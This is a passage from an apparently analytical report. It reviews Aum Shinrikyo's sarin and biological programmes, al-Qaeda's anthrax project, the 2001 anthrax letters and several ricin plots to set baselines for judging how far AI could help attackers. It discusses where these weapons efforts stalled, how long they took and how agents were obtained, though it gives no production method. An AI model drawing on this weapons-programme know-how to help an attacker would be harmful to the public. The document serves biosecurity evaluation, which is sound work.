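Endo kept his job because of his standing in the sect. He held one of the highest spiritual ranks, and he was valuable as a fundraiser because he had suggested that new members pay thousands of dollars to drink Asahara's blood. He later became the sect's "minister of health". Tsuchiya, a quiet latecomer, ranked below people who knew much less chemistry. In April 1994 he objected to a production method that Nakagawa and a manager preferred, and Murai scolded him severely. Murai had also ignored a subordinate's warning that the truck for the second attack on Ikeda would catch fire.

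This preference for loyalty was partly a result of secrecy. Aum's leaders could not advertise for a bacteriologist as a company would, so they chose whichever trusted member seemed closest to qualified. They also insisted on making things themselves, for fear that somebody would trace a purchase, and they could not ask outsiders for advice. In the terms Danzig and colleagues borrow from economics, Aum had plenty of demand for weapons and the money to back it, but a short supply of skills.

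The leaders did most of the sensitive work themselves, so it stopped whenever they were distracted. After the arrests of 1990, three of them spent about 50 days in custody, and lawsuits with the local village occupied the rest. According to CNAS, the leaders also often exaggerated the progress of their favourite projects to win Asahara's approval. The November 1993 attack on Ikeda included Endo's botulinum as well as sarin, apparently so that Endo could claim a share of any success.

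Asahara's demands changed constantly. His followers looked for uranium in Australia, studied plasma weapons and, according to Bleek, visited an archive in Serbia to read about machines that could cause earthquakes. Nakagawa told the CNAS team that everything depended on Asahara's mood. Tsuchiya had to make illegal drugs and several other poisons while he was working on sarin. Deadlines were also unrealistic. The sect went from a first laboratory sample to a finished factory building in about two months, without the engineering work that normally comes in between.

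The police largely left Aum alone. Relatives found one of the sect's badges in Sakamoto's flat after the family disappeared in 1989, but the investigation made no progress. In late 1994, officers found chemical traces of sarin production outside Satyan 7, but no Japanese law at the time prohibited making poison gas. Aum's legal status as a religious organisation also partly shielded it from official scrutiny.

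Even this weak pressure badly disrupted the sect's weapons programmes. The sect dismantled its first weapons sites after the 1990 arrests, and it moved its anthrax work out of Tokyo when the neighbours complained. After a newspaper reported the chemical traces on 1 January 1995, the leaders had their stock of sarin destroyed and barred their chemists from weapons work. When they learned of a police raid planned for 22 March, they decided to strike first, in what became the sect's worst attack. They had only two days to prepare, so the sarin they used in Tokyo was of poor quality, which probably limited the number of deaths.

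### A costly failure or a near miss

Bergen argues in CTC Sentinel that the case shows how hard these weapons are to make. Aum recruited scientists and had enormous sums of money, yet it killed only 13 people in a crowded, enclosed subway. He concludes that such groups could cause panic but could not build true weapons of mass destruction. Zanders took a similar view in 1999. He thought it was clearly feasible for terrorists to acquire chemical or biological weapons, but he expected them to face enormous obstacles and end up with agents well below military quality. He also complained that analysts tended to assume a group would succeed once it had shown an interest.

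Danzig and colleagues draw a more worrying lesson from much the same facts. They were impressed by how often Aum failed and then tried again. It replaced one agent with another, and after the fire it built a better truck. They compare the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which only one chamber is loaded. Nakagawa believed that the factory would have succeeded within a few more years. Danzig and colleagues think the death toll in Tokyo reflects the circumstances of that one attack and understates what the sect could do.

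Bergen is right that money and scientists did not produce a weapon of mass destruction, and the biological programme fully supports his point. But his comparison of inputs with results is too simple. He compares the sect's entire fortune with a single attack, for which a handful of members made the sarin in haste, and he leaves out the deaths in Matsumoto.

The argument from persistence is strong for chemistry and weak for biology. The sect appears to have learned between its first sarin sample in July 1993 and its fatal attack in June 1994, a period that included two failed attacks on Ikeda and another on a hostile lawyer. Endo's biological group also rebuilt its equipment and changed agents, but after five years it had made nobody ill. There is reason to doubt Nakagawa's forecast of what the sarin factory, Satyan 7, could have done with more time. He was a doctor with no experience of industrial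 production, and the factory had been going wrong for more than a year when he and his colleagues had to give it up.

Bergen's reading implies that an evaluator's baseline for a rich group should depend less on the group's budget than on the few people who do the technical work and whether anyone listens to them. For biological weapons in particular, the record gives no reason to assume that such a group would succeed without AI.

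Danzig and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a chemist needs weeks to make a chemical weapon and a biologist needs months to make a biological one. Aum's chemists needed weeks to make a sample but almost a year to carry out an attack that killed. A test that gives its participants one attempt, or the eight weeks that Hong and colleagues allowed, may represent an impatient amateur well enough. An evaluator would learn little from it about a group that can keep trying after a dozen failures. The chemical baseline for such a group must be above zero, because Aum killed people with sarin before any AI system could have helped it.

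Aum is also a single, unusual case. Zanders knew of no other organisation that had tried to acquire and use military agents on a large scale. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, observes that security services and policymakers nevertheless continued to treat the sect as the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism. Few other groups are likely to have as much money and as much freedom from the police, and few would put a virologist in charge of a bacteriological programme because of his rank. The money and freedom helped Aum's programmes while the appointment hindered them, so its record is not a reliable upper or lower limit on what a well-funded group can do.

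## Al-Qaeda's anthrax effort before and after September 2001

Al-Qaeda, like Aum Shinrikyo, had plenty of money when it decided to make a biological weapon, but it seems to have spent very little of it on the project. The work began in Afghanistan in 1999 and relied mainly on two scientists. The only published budget figure is between $2,000 and $4,000. The project led to no known attack, and it collapsed in late 2001, when the United States invaded Afghanistan after the September 11 attacks. Specialists still disagree about whether the scientists ever obtained a dangerous strain of anthrax.

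### A surgeon looks for a specialist

Ayman al-Zawahiri, an Egyptian surgeon and Osama bin Laden's deputy, started the anthrax project with Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. Some of their messages survive because a Wall Street Journal reporter bought two computers in Kabul. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna draw on these messages in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (2009).

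In April 1999 Zawahiri told Atef that he had been reading about biological weapons. Al-Qaeda had noticed them, he wrote, only because "the enemy" kept announcing how easy they were to make. He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who had held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. Pita and Gunaratna note that George Tenet, then director of the CIA, thought Aum's attack on Tokyo had prompted the interest. Zawahiri advised Atef that finding a specialist was the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to proceed, and the two men started the programme in May.

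Al-Qaeda's first specialist was Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani with a doctorate in microbiology who worked for a government research council. In 1999 he went to Europe, where he visited a high-security laboratory and tried without success to obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax and vaccines against it. Searchers later found his letters to Zawahiri near Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan. Leitenberg (2005) examined the declassified pages in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, a study for the US Army War College. Rauf had sketched a laboratory and worked out what staff and training it would need, but according to Leitenberg he was unwilling to do any of the laboratory work himself. Al-Qaeda's one known recruit with a doctorate therefore contributed planning and purchasing, but no laboratory work.

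Rauf also complained to Zawahiri that the money he had would only pay for vaccine strains, and that he would need at least his air fare to keep looking elsewhere. Zawahiri was unhappy with Rauf's results and attitude, and dropped him in 2000.

To replace him, Atef went through Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the September 11 attacks, to Hambali, a leader of the Southeast Asian militant group Jemaah Islamiyah. Hambali offered Yazid Sufaat, a fellow member. Sufaat had a bachelor's degree in biological sciences from California State University in Sacramento and had served in the Malaysian army's medical corps. He also owned a company that tested blood and urine for drugs. He showed his commitment by lending his flat in Kuala Lumpur to two of the future September 11 hijackers and taking part in a series of church bombings in Indonesia in December 2000.

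Al-Qaeda had replaced a scientist who had a doctorate but doubtful loyalty with a loyal man who had a bachelor's degree. Aum's leaders made a similar compromise when they gave their bacterial programme to Endo, a virologist they trusted, although they never tried an outsider first. Secret groups may often have to choose between loyalty and expertise. If so, a tier that assumes both commitment and the right doctorate describes a group that was unusually lucky in its recruiting.

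### One after the other, or side by side

Pita and Gunaratna describe two phases, with Sufaat taking over Rauf's work at a hospital laboratory in Kandahar. A former CIA officer says instead that Zawahiri ran two parallel networks from early 1999. In this account, Rauf was to equip a laboratory while Sufaat worked on the organism, and each reported to Zawahiri without knowing the other existed.

The dates support the first version. In *CIA Director Tenet on Anthrax & Al Qaeda*, an excerpt from his memoir, Tenet writes that Hambali introduced Sufaat to Zawahiri in 2000. The 9/11 Commission's *Al Qaeda Aims at the American Homeland* (2004), a chapter of the official report on the attacks, also says that Sufaat took over an existing programme. Leitenberg quotes another commission note that says Sufaat started work after the church bombings, by which time Rauf had probably left.

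The two men may still have known little about each other. None of these accounts mentions a meeting between them, and al-Qaeda had good reason to keep them apart. But if Sufaat inherited a laboratory that Rauf had planned, he must have realised that someone else had worked on the project before him.

The difference affects the staff count, because al-Qaeda had one scientist at a time in one version and two at once, with different jobs, in the other. Neither version includes the mixed team of specialists that Pita and Gunaratna think such a project requires. They point out that even the American and Soviet state programmes, which had such teams, abandoned some lines of research as failures.

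### A rich organisation and a poor project

The CIA later estimated that al-Qaeda needed about $30 million a year to operate before September 2001, and that nearly all of it came from donations. The documented budget for the weapons project was roughly one ten-thousandth of that annual sum.

The $2,000 to $4,000 was only an initial sum, and it may not have paid for anthrax. Leitenberg thinks the early money went on an attempt to make a chemical weapon, which Zawahiri dismissed after several months as "wasted effort and money". The total cost was surely higher, though no one seems to have added up what al-Qaeda paid for Rauf's travels, Sufaat's equipment or the laboratory. Even a total a hundred times the upper figure would have been $400,000, or little more than 1 percent of what the organisation spent in a year.

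Judged by its wealth, al-Qaeda would fall in Righetti's third tier, but its documented weapons budget is too small even for his lowest, which starts at $10,000. The gap between wealth and weapons budget is far wider than it was with Aum, and Rauf's letters and the accounts both show the shortage of money.

Al-Qaeda's leaders had other priorities. According to the 9/11 Commission, when Khalid Sheikh Mohammed proposed an attack on the Israeli city of Eilat in the summer of 2001, bin Laden liked the idea but told him to concentrate on the September 11 plot first. There is no record of a similar conversation about anthrax, but the small sums given to the project suggest that it ranked low too, even though it had a powerful sponsor in Zawahiri, who took a personal interest in it.

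The main official account is hard to reconcile with such a tiny budget. The WMD Commission's *Al-Qa'ida in Afghanistan* (2005) is a chapter from a presidential inquiry, led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, into American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. It describes al-Qaeda's biological programme as extensive and well organised, with several sites in Afghanistan, two of them with commercial equipment and trained operators. Either most of the spending is missing from the public record, or "extensive" overstates what was there.

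### Failure first, then interruption

The 9/11 Commission found that Sufaat spent several months of 2001 trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory he had helped set up near Kandahar airport. He had a little over nine months at most between the church bombings of 24 December 2000 and the start of the American bombing of Afghanistan on 7 October 2001. Leitenberg reports that Sufaat and Hambali apparently made four buying trips to Karachi, more than 1,000 kilometres away, which together may have taken up to a month of that time. Leitenberg doubts that the laboratory was working at all by the time al-Qaeda lost it.

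After the invasion, Sufaat fled to Karachi and then to Indonesia. There he asked a relative of Hambali's, who worked in the microbiology division of an Indonesian institute, to help restart the programme, but the man refused. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December 2001 and held him until November 2008. According to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Al Qaeda's Anthrax Program Was A Threat Too*, they did not know when they arrested him that he had worked on anthrax. Pakistan arrested Rauf in October or December 2001, depending on the source, and freed him in 2003 for lack of evidence.

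Al-Qaeda's anthrax effort should be recorded as three attempts that ended for different reasons, rather than as a single two-and-a-half-year failure or one caused entirely by the invasion. Rauf failed at the material stage. Nobody stopped him, and he had the right degree, a respectable employer and the freedom to travel, but he came back without a strain. Sufaat's work is a censored case because the invasion cut it short, and nobody knows whether he would have succeeded or how long he would have needed. The attempt to resume in Indonesia failed for organisational reasons, because al-Qaeda had lost its refuge and could not recruit the one person who might have replaced what it had left behind.

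The invasion of Afghanistan that interrupted al-Qaeda's anthrax effort was a response to the group's own attacks in September 2001. Because the effort was interrupted, and there is no good evidence that it reached production on any scale, let alone delivery, the case cannot show that a similar group would have failed at either stage.

### Whether al-Qaeda ever had a dangerous strain

According to the WMD Commission, intelligence reports supported the hypothesis that al-Qaeda had acquired several biological agents, possibly as early as 1999, and had the equipment for limited production of one the commission called "Agent X" to keep its name secret. Other reports indicated that al-Qaeda had isolated cultures of Agent X. The former CIA officer who describes two parallel networks says that Sufaat gave Zawahiri and Hambali a week-long briefing in August 2001 on a reportedly successful effort to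 produce a lethal strain.

Leitenberg believes that al-Qaeda never had a dangerous strain of anthrax. He thinks Agent X was almost certainly anthrax, with botulinum toxin the next most likely candidate. In the 1999 letters, Rauf admits that he has no disease-causing culture and that the one available to him is harmless. After his capture in August 2003, Hambali reportedly told interrogators that Sufaat had also been unable to obtain a dangerous strain. The only anthrax that Leitenberg could identify as available to the group was a vaccine strain, which is also what Aum had. American and Malaysian security officials told reporters that the programme was at an early "conceptual stage" when the invasion of Afghanistan ended it.

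Rauf's letters are the best evidence on either side. He wrote them at the time, only for his sponsor, and he reported failure even though he was asking for more money and had reason to exaggerate his progress. But the letters date from 1999, so they cannot settle what Sufaat did two years later. The only evidence for 2001 is secret reports and a prisoner's reported statement, and the two conflict. The WMD Commission noted that questions remained about the reliability of the reports it used. According to Leitenberg, a commission member, asked whether this intelligence deserved more trust than the earlier claims about Iraq's biological weapons, replied that people should be just as sceptical.

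On this evidence, al-Qaeda probably had no dangerous strain in 1999, and nobody has publicly shown that it had one later. By the definitions set out earlier, the project was an attempt, and acquisition is unproven.

How close al-Qaeda came to success depends partly on whether success means acquiring a dangerous culture or causing mass casualties. If Sufaat did isolate such a culture in 2001, a few more months might have mattered a great deal, but al-Qaeda would still have been far from causing mass casualties. Pita and Gunaratna stress that production, storage and delivery each require separate expertise, and al-Qaeda had one man with a bachelor's degree in a new laboratory.

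A capability evaluation that tests whether an AI system can explain published science would not measure what held Rauf back. He knew the professional literature well, and he complained in his letters about access and money. The searchers who found the letters also found 11 books and 21 scientific papers, most from the 1950s and 1960s, though some were of little practical use. Sufaat had less training and may have needed more practical guidance, but too little is known about his work to say where he got stuck.

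### How the official estimates changed

Leitenberg collected American officials' public statements about the programme. The table lists some of them beside the classified assessments that the WMD Commission describes.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | US intelligence assessment | Al-Qaeda had "probably" acquired at least a small quantity of Agent X |
| February 2002 | General Tommy Franks, US commander in Afghanistan | Searches of more than 110 sites had found no evidence that al-Qaeda had made a chemical or biological weapon |
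| February 2002 | George Tenet, CIA director | Bin Laden was pursuing a sophisticated research programme |
| 2003 | George Tenet | Bin Laden had a sophisticated biological weapons capability |
| February 2004 | George Tenet | The anthrax programme was one of the most immediate terrorist CBRN threats |
| March 2005 | WMD Commission | The programme was further along than analysts had thought, but some of the reporting might be unreliable |

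The two judgements of February 2002 are compatible, because Franks was talking about finished weapons and Tenet about research. In 2002 Tenet said al-Qaeda was "pursuing" a programme, but in 2003 he said it had a "capability", a change that is much harder to justify. Leitenberg objects that the new wording implied far more than the declassified documents could support. By early 2005 the heads of the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had become vaguer again and mostly mentioned biological weapons together with chemical and nuclear ones.

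The WMD Commission's main finding, that the programme was more advanced than analysts had assessed, can also mislead. Analysts had already judged in October 2001 that al-Qaeda probably had a sample of Agent X. (The commission treats this as a pre-war estimate, but analysts completed it two weeks after the bombing began, when the anthrax letters were already making Americans ill.) The judgement about the strain therefore hardly changed. The surprise was that al-Qaeda had sites, equipment and staff working on the agent. Leitenberg adds that anything the soldiers found was bound to look advanced if analysts had known almost nothing before the war.

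Analysts had also disagreed about the threat before the war. In 2000, some specialists in state weapons programmes thought their counterterrorism colleagues were exaggerating it, because Afghanistan lacked the infrastructure for sophisticated weapons. These specialists underestimated how much work was going on, but nobody has yet shown that they were wrong about what that work could produce.

### Secret files and prisoners' statements

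Much of this history is impossible to check. The WMD Commission withheld large parts of its findings, and its endnotes on the biological programme mostly cite classified documents. Pita and Gunaratna rely on unnamed intelligence officers for several important episodes, including Rauf's dismissal and the refusal in Indonesia.

The 9/11 Commission warns that its chapter depends heavily on what captured al-Qaeda members told interrogators. The Commission could submit questions but could not meet the prisoners or speak to the interrogators. One of the main sources on Sufaat was Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, whom Pakistani forces captured in March 2003 at the home of a Pakistani microbiologist. The CIA waterboarded him that month. At a military hearing in 2007, he claimed to have been involved in the biological programme after Atef's death, and said he had made false statements because of how his captors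 had treated him.

The Washington Examiner article defends the value of his interrogation against Peter Bergen, who doubts that it produced much of importance. The interrogation may well have helped investigators identify Sufaat, who was already in custody in Malaysia. But a statement that helped identify him may still be worthless as evidence of what he achieved.

The documents are more trustworthy, but investigators obtained them only because of the invasion. An official in the CIA's Counterterrorist Center told the WMD Commission that his colleagues had "entirely missed" the size of the Agent X programme, and might still not have understood it without a couple of key documents from Afghanistan. If a project run by the world's most wanted group could escape notice for two years, smaller projects that ended quietly have probably left no record.

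## The 2001 anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone in the United States mailed letters containing anthrax spores, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The US government concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory, had acted alone in sending them. Ivins had died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. The harm is well documented, but almost everything an evaluator would want to know about the attacker depends on whether the government identified the right man.

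The official account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Two letters, to the NBC newsreader Tom Brokaw and to the New York Post, were postmarked 18 September, a week after the September 11 attacks. Two more, to the US senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy, were postmarked 9 October. All four were dated 11 September and contained slogans imitating Islamist extremists. Investigators later traced them to one letterbox in Princeton, New Jersey. An outbreak at American Media, a publisher in Florida, suggests there was at least one more letter, which nobody found.

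Sources differ on the number of letters. The Justice Department counts at least five, while GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), a review by Congress's auditors, counts at least seven because it includes letters to the broadcasters ABC and CBS. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthrax Letters* says FBI investigators believed there were only four, and it gives 23 infections instead of the official 22.

None of the five people killed was an addressee. They were a photo editor at American Media, two workers at a postal depot in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, whose mail had probably picked up spores from other letters. Doctors mistook the first skin infections for spider bites and other harmless complaints. Nobody suspected an attack until two American Media employees turned up in the same hospital with inhaled anthrax, more than two weeks after the first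 postmarks.

### The government's case

Ivins had a doctorate in microbiology and had worked with anthrax since 1980 at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland, mostly on vaccines. The case against him combined genetic evidence with his access to anthrax, his working hours and his conduct.

The letters contained the Ames strain, which scientists have found only once in nature, in a dead cow in Texas in 1981. When a technician grew bacteria from the letters, a few colonies looked unusual because of mutations. The FBI collected 1,070 samples of the strain from every laboratory it knew had held it, 15 in the United States and three abroad, and outside laboratories developed tests to screen the samples for four of the mutations. Only eight samples had all four, and investigators traced all eight to a single flask. Ivins had created its contents in 1997 and had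 been in charge of the flask ever since.

In September and October 2001, fourteen people could enter the rooms that housed the flask. Others had access to it earlier, and Ivins had sent samples to two outside laboratories. The Justice Department says it ruled out everyone but Ivins by checking working hours, skills, travel and alibis.

Ivins's hours in the secure laboratory looked suspicious. From January to July 2001 he spent less than nine hours in total there outside normal working time. His after-hours time rose to 11 hours in August and 31 in September, then fell to 16 in October and three in December. He was there alone on the three evenings before the September letters and on eight evenings in a row before the October ones. Notes on laboratory mice accounted for short visits on five of those evenings. For the rest, he said he had wanted to get away from a difficult home life.

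The Department also relied on his behaviour. He habitually drove long distances to post parcels under false names, and he was obsessed with a student sorority that had an office beside the Princeton letterbox. He tested his workplace for anthrax without permission, gave the FBI questionable samples from his flask, and threw away a book about secret codes after agents searched his home in 2007. His vaccine programme was in trouble before the attacks and recovered after them, which investigators took as his motive.

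The case of an earlier suspect, Steven Hatfill, shows why evidence about conduct must be interpreted carefully. Hatfill had worked at the same institute until 1999 and was publicly identified as a person of interest in August 2002. He had collected an antibiotic used against anthrax two days before each mailing, and he had given presentations about anthrax attacks by post. Both facts had innocent explanations, since he had a persistent infection and people in biodefence often drew up such scenarios for training. He had never had access to the rooms with the flask, and the Department cleared him.

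Investigators looked into 1,040 people, more than 400 of them in depth. In a group that large, some were bound to look guilty by coincidence. Much of the evidence about Ivins's conduct also dates from 2007 and 2008, when he was mentally ill and knew that the FBI suspected him, so he might have behaved strangely even if he was innocent. The laboratory's entry records are better evidence because they date from 2001, before anyone suspected him.

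No physical trace connected Ivins himself to the letters. Fibres on the envelopes matched nothing that investigators had seized, and the only human DNA found came from an FBI technician. The letters were photocopies, but they matched none of the copiers that investigators checked in and around laboratories that held the strain.

### What outside reviewers made of the science

In 2008, the FBI asked for an independent review of its scientific work. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with Ivins's flask as the source but did not prove it. Some of the mutations might have arisen independently in other cultures, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility. The FBI's instructions to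 the laboratories that supplied samples were imprecise, and the Council could not confirm that the collection covered every laboratory with the strain.

The Council also thought the Department had overstated the genetic evidence that one of Ivins's samples did not come from his flask. This weakens part of the evidence about his conduct, because the Department had treated that sample as a sign of guilt.

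The Council did not assess the interviews, the working hours or the other police evidence, and it took no view on anyone's guilt. KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011), a radio news report, presented the review as a rebuke to the FBI, which is fair with regard to the genetics.

The U.S. Department of Justice replied the same day in *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches*, saying that science had provided leads but that the "totality of the investigative process" had decided the case. This is a reasonable defence, since few investigations rest on laboratory work alone, but it retreats from the Department's position a year earlier. The Department had then said that its scientists had "conclusively identified" the flask as the source, and had counted the spores as direct evidence against Ivins.

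The rest of the case also depends heavily on the flask. Investigators used it to narrow a large pool of suspects to people with access to it, and Ivins's late evenings looked suspicious partly because he spent them where he kept the flask. If the spores came from somewhere else, much of the other evidence is far weaker.

In 2014 GAO found that the genetic tests were generally sound, although one of the four contractors had skipped a step in checking its test. GAO was more critical of how the FBI had interpreted the results, because the FBI had not measured their uncertainty and did not fully understand how the mutations arise. Without that knowledge, it is hard to estimate how often an unrelated culture would match the letters by chance. GAO took no position on the FBI's conclusion about Ivins.

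A separate weakness in the evidence about working hours is that the Council found no scientific basis for estimating how long the sender needed to prepare the material. It thought preparation could have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months. The Department assumed that Ivins did the work in the weeks around the mailings. It had some grounds, because the letters refer to 11 September and the October material was better than the September material. But the date in the letters shows only when the sender wrote them, and radiocarbon tests on the Leahy letter establish only that its contents were produced after 1998. Ivins's late hours also began to rise in mid-August, before the 11 September attacks.

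Ivins is still the most likely sender on the public evidence. He controlled the suspected flask, had the skill, had no alibi for either mailing and never explained his hours well. But no defence lawyer cross-examined the government's witnesses, and outsiders cannot reconstruct the whole case because the Department left grand jury material, sealed court orders and an off-the-record interview with Ivins out of its summary, and the Council did not see classified documents.

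### Two profiles of the attacker

The doubt about whether Ivins was responsible matters more for calibrating the attacker tiers than for the history of the attack. The table gives two answers to each of the seven questions asked of every case, one assuming the government is right about him and one assuming it is wrong.

| | If Ivins acted alone | If Ivins was not the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Almost nothing of his own | Unknown |
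| Staff | One person | Unknown |
| Skill | Doctorate, 21 years of work with anthrax, more than 50 publications | Some skill in microbiology, level unknown |
| Facilities | A secure state laboratory | Unknown |
| Time | Probably days or weeks, after two decades of experience | Unknown; days to months for the material |
| Failure point | None before use; secrecy held for years | None before use; secrecy still holds |
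| Outcome | 5 deaths and 17 other infections | The same |

If Ivins was the sender, his job gave him nearly everything that other attackers had to buy or recruit. The Army supplied the laboratory, the equipment and the bacteria. Another Army site had produced most of the flask's original contents because Ivins's institute lacked the capacity. He would have acted alone but relied on the work of many people who did not know how he would use it. The Rajneeshees' clinic gave them a similar advantage on a smaller scale, but al-Qaeda's Rauf never obtained a dangerous strain like the one in Ivins's cold room.

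As a leading expert on anthrax, he even examined the material for the FBI in October 2001 and advised agents early in the investigation.

The attack was cheap only because the government had already paid for the attacker's training, facilities and material. An evaluator who recorded only a staff of one and a budget close to zero would miss this and conclude that almost anybody could carry out such an attack. A useful profile should therefore list the money and staff the attacker provided separately from those the employer had already provided.

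The number of people with such access is also small. The Justice Department counted at most 377 people at the institute who might have been able to reach the flask at some time between 1997 and the attacks, compared with the 20 million graduates in Righetti's estimate. A lone insider and a lone graduate with a home laboratory may both appear as "one person" in a list of incidents, but evidence about one is of little use for judging the other.

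A few facts would hold even if the attribution turned out to be wrong. The bacteria almost certainly came from a laboratory's stock, because the strain is rare in nature. None of the laboratories known to hold the strain had it in the form found in the letters, so somebody must have done skilled work on it. The FBI's behavioural analysts were nearly certain that one person wrote all the letters, but that person may have had help.

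The range of possible senders would then be wide, including another insider or a group that had acquired a sample from an insider. Late in its review, the Council learned that samples from an overseas site, allegedly used for a terrorist group's anthrax programme, had given inconsistent traces of the same strain. It asked for a fuller study. The Justice Department had found no link between al-Qaeda and the letters.

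Evaluators can allow for doubt about the official account by weighting the case. An evaluator who thinks the account is 80 percent likely to be true could count the letters as 0.8 of a lone-insider case and leave the other 0.2 unclassified. The weight would be a personal judgement, but anyone who later used the figures could see the doubt, which would be hidden if the letters were counted as a full lone-insider case.

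*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats the official account as settled and uses the letters as a precedent for AI-assisted attacks. It raises the concern that AI could allow people with less specialised knowledge and fewer resources to do something similar. The letters are weak support for that concern, though it may be right. If Ivins was the sender, his access mattered at least as much as his knowledge, and a chatbot cannot supply material from an Army laboratory. If he was not the sender, nobody knows how much knowledge the attack required.

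### The claim that only a state could have done it

In October 2001 many people thought the letters might have come from a government. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported fears that the anthrax came from one of about 13 countries suspected of developing biological weapons. A week later *Bigger anthrax threat* (Weiss, 2001), a Washington Post report, quoted unnamed sources who said the spores in the Daschle letter had been treated with a highly sophisticated additive. Only the United States, the former Soviet Union and Iraq were thought able to make it. The New York Times carried a similar story, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Under Anthrax Attack; Bioterror Source Unknown*, but the White House was more cautious.

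Scientists soon supported the idea. In May 2002, 16 scientists and physicians working for the government described the powder as "weapons-grade" in a medical journal, according to Scientific American's *Seven Years Later*. A military pathology institute also reported finding a substance that seemed to be the additive.

Investigators eventually rejected the claim. More precise tests at Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, showed that the substance was inside the spores and had got there naturally as they formed. An Army scientist who had said in 2001 that the spores were weaponised withdrew the statement in 2008, telling the Los Angeles Times, "I believe I made an honest mistake." The National Research Council also found no evidence of a deliberate additive, although it received no convincing explanation for a discrepancy in the measurements of the New York Post letter.

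The Justice Department dropped the idea of a state weapon but still maintained that the sender had significant technical skill. It cited the purity of the spores and the opinion of Ivins, who had told the FBI that these were not "garage" spores. His opinion is odd support for the official account because, if he was guilty, he knew how the spores were made but also had reason to mislead the FBI. The Council, which had no suspect to consider, could not reach a significant conclusion about the sender's skill.

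These claims could have a large effect on a set of tiers. Anyone relying on newspapers in late October 2001 would have put the attack near the top of Righetti's ladder. According to the official account, the attacker was one employee who spent almost nothing. If that account is correct, the early reports were right that a government laboratory supplied the bacteria, but no government ordered the attack or paid for it as a weapons project.

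Putting the letters in the top tier would also distort the tiers below it. The list of attacks by individuals would lose a case in which people died, so the baseline for a lone expert would be too low. Evaluators might then credit an AI system with giving such an expert a capability that the expert already had. But listing the case under individuals without mentioning the laboratory would make the baseline too high for anyone who lacks one.

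### Why only five people died

The five deaths are probably not the most that one person could cause with anthrax, which several states have developed as a weapon. Letters addressed to particular people are a poor way to reach a crowd, and these letters also warned their readers. The September letters told them to take penicillin, and the October letters named anthrax. About 10,000 people then took antibiotics as a precaution. A sender who wanted to kill as many people as possible probably would not have given them a reason to seek treatment.

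The Justice Department's theory of the motive is consistent with this, since a man who hoped to save a vaccine programme needed public fear more than deaths. But the theory assumes that the department identified the right man, so it isn't independent evidence of what the sender wanted.

Whatever the aim, the sender was willing to kill. Officials announced on 4 October that Robert Stevens, the photo editor in Florida, had anthrax, and he died the next day. The sender posted the October letters in the Princeton letterbox no earlier than the afternoon of 6 October, and had probably heard by then that anthrax had killed a man. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the new letters contained a more potent form of anthrax.

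The low toll also doesn't show that the sender could have killed thousands. That would have required a different delivery method, and there is no evidence that the sender had or tried to develop one. The letters support a baseline probability above zero that a lone expert with laboratory access will kill a few people, but they provide almost no evidence about the chance of mass casualties.

A test that counts only large numbers of victims also measures this attack poorly. The letters infected 22 people, well below Gupta and colleagues' threshold of 100, so a simple score would group them with al-Qaeda's project, which harmed nobody. Yet five of the 11 people who developed inhaled anthrax died, whereas all 751 of the Rajneeshees' victims survived. The letters also contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms. One large sorting centre stayed shut for more than two years and another for more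 than three, and the clean-up on Capitol Hill alone cost $27 million.

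## Individuals and small cells without a state laboratory

Whoever sent the anthrax letters had bacteria from a specialised laboratory, but most people who plan a chemical or biological attack alone or with a partner have a home, an internet connection and very little money. The five cases below differ in the plotters' training and in how far they got. Four have led to at least one conviction, while the fifth, from the Indian state of Gujarat, so far consists of accusations.

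| Case | Relevant training | Helpers | Known period of work | How it came to light | Outcome | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 1996 | Hospital laboratory technician | None known | Unknown | Investigators traced the bacteria | 12 people ill | Conviction |
| London, 2003 | None known | Several suspects, none convicted | Unknown | Informant | No poison found | Conviction |
| Derby, 2016 | One of the two was a pharmacist | None beyond the couple | Part of 2016 | Arrest by counterterrorism police | Poison plan dropped for a bomb, never used | Two convictions |
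| Cologne, 2018 | None known | Wife and online advisers | About four weeks | Online purchases and a tip from the public | Poison made, not used | Two convictions |
| Gujarat, 2025 | Medical degree | Two men and a foreign handler, allegedly | Unknown | Police stopped a car | No known use | Charges filed in May 2026 |

None of the five cases has a reliable spending total. The Dallas technician needed almost no money because her employer already had the bacteria. The Cologne plotter shopped online and asked his wife for 1,000 euros in cash, which he never got, so he probably spent hundreds of euros rather than thousands. In the Gujarat case, investigators say money came from abroad, but the amount is unclear.

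Four of the five cases involve ricin, a poison found in castor beans. Ricin does not spread from person to person, so none of these four plots could have started an epidemic.

### Four weeks in Cologne

Sief Allah H., a 29-year-old Tunisian, lived in a Cologne apartment block with his German wife and two children. In autumn 2017 he twice set out for Syria, probably to join Islamic State, but got no further than Turkey. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tunisian man allegedly made ricin for German attack, prosecutor says* (2018), prosecutors believed he began buying materials in mid-May 2018 and made ricin in June. Police arrested him on 12 June, about four weeks after the first alleged purchase.

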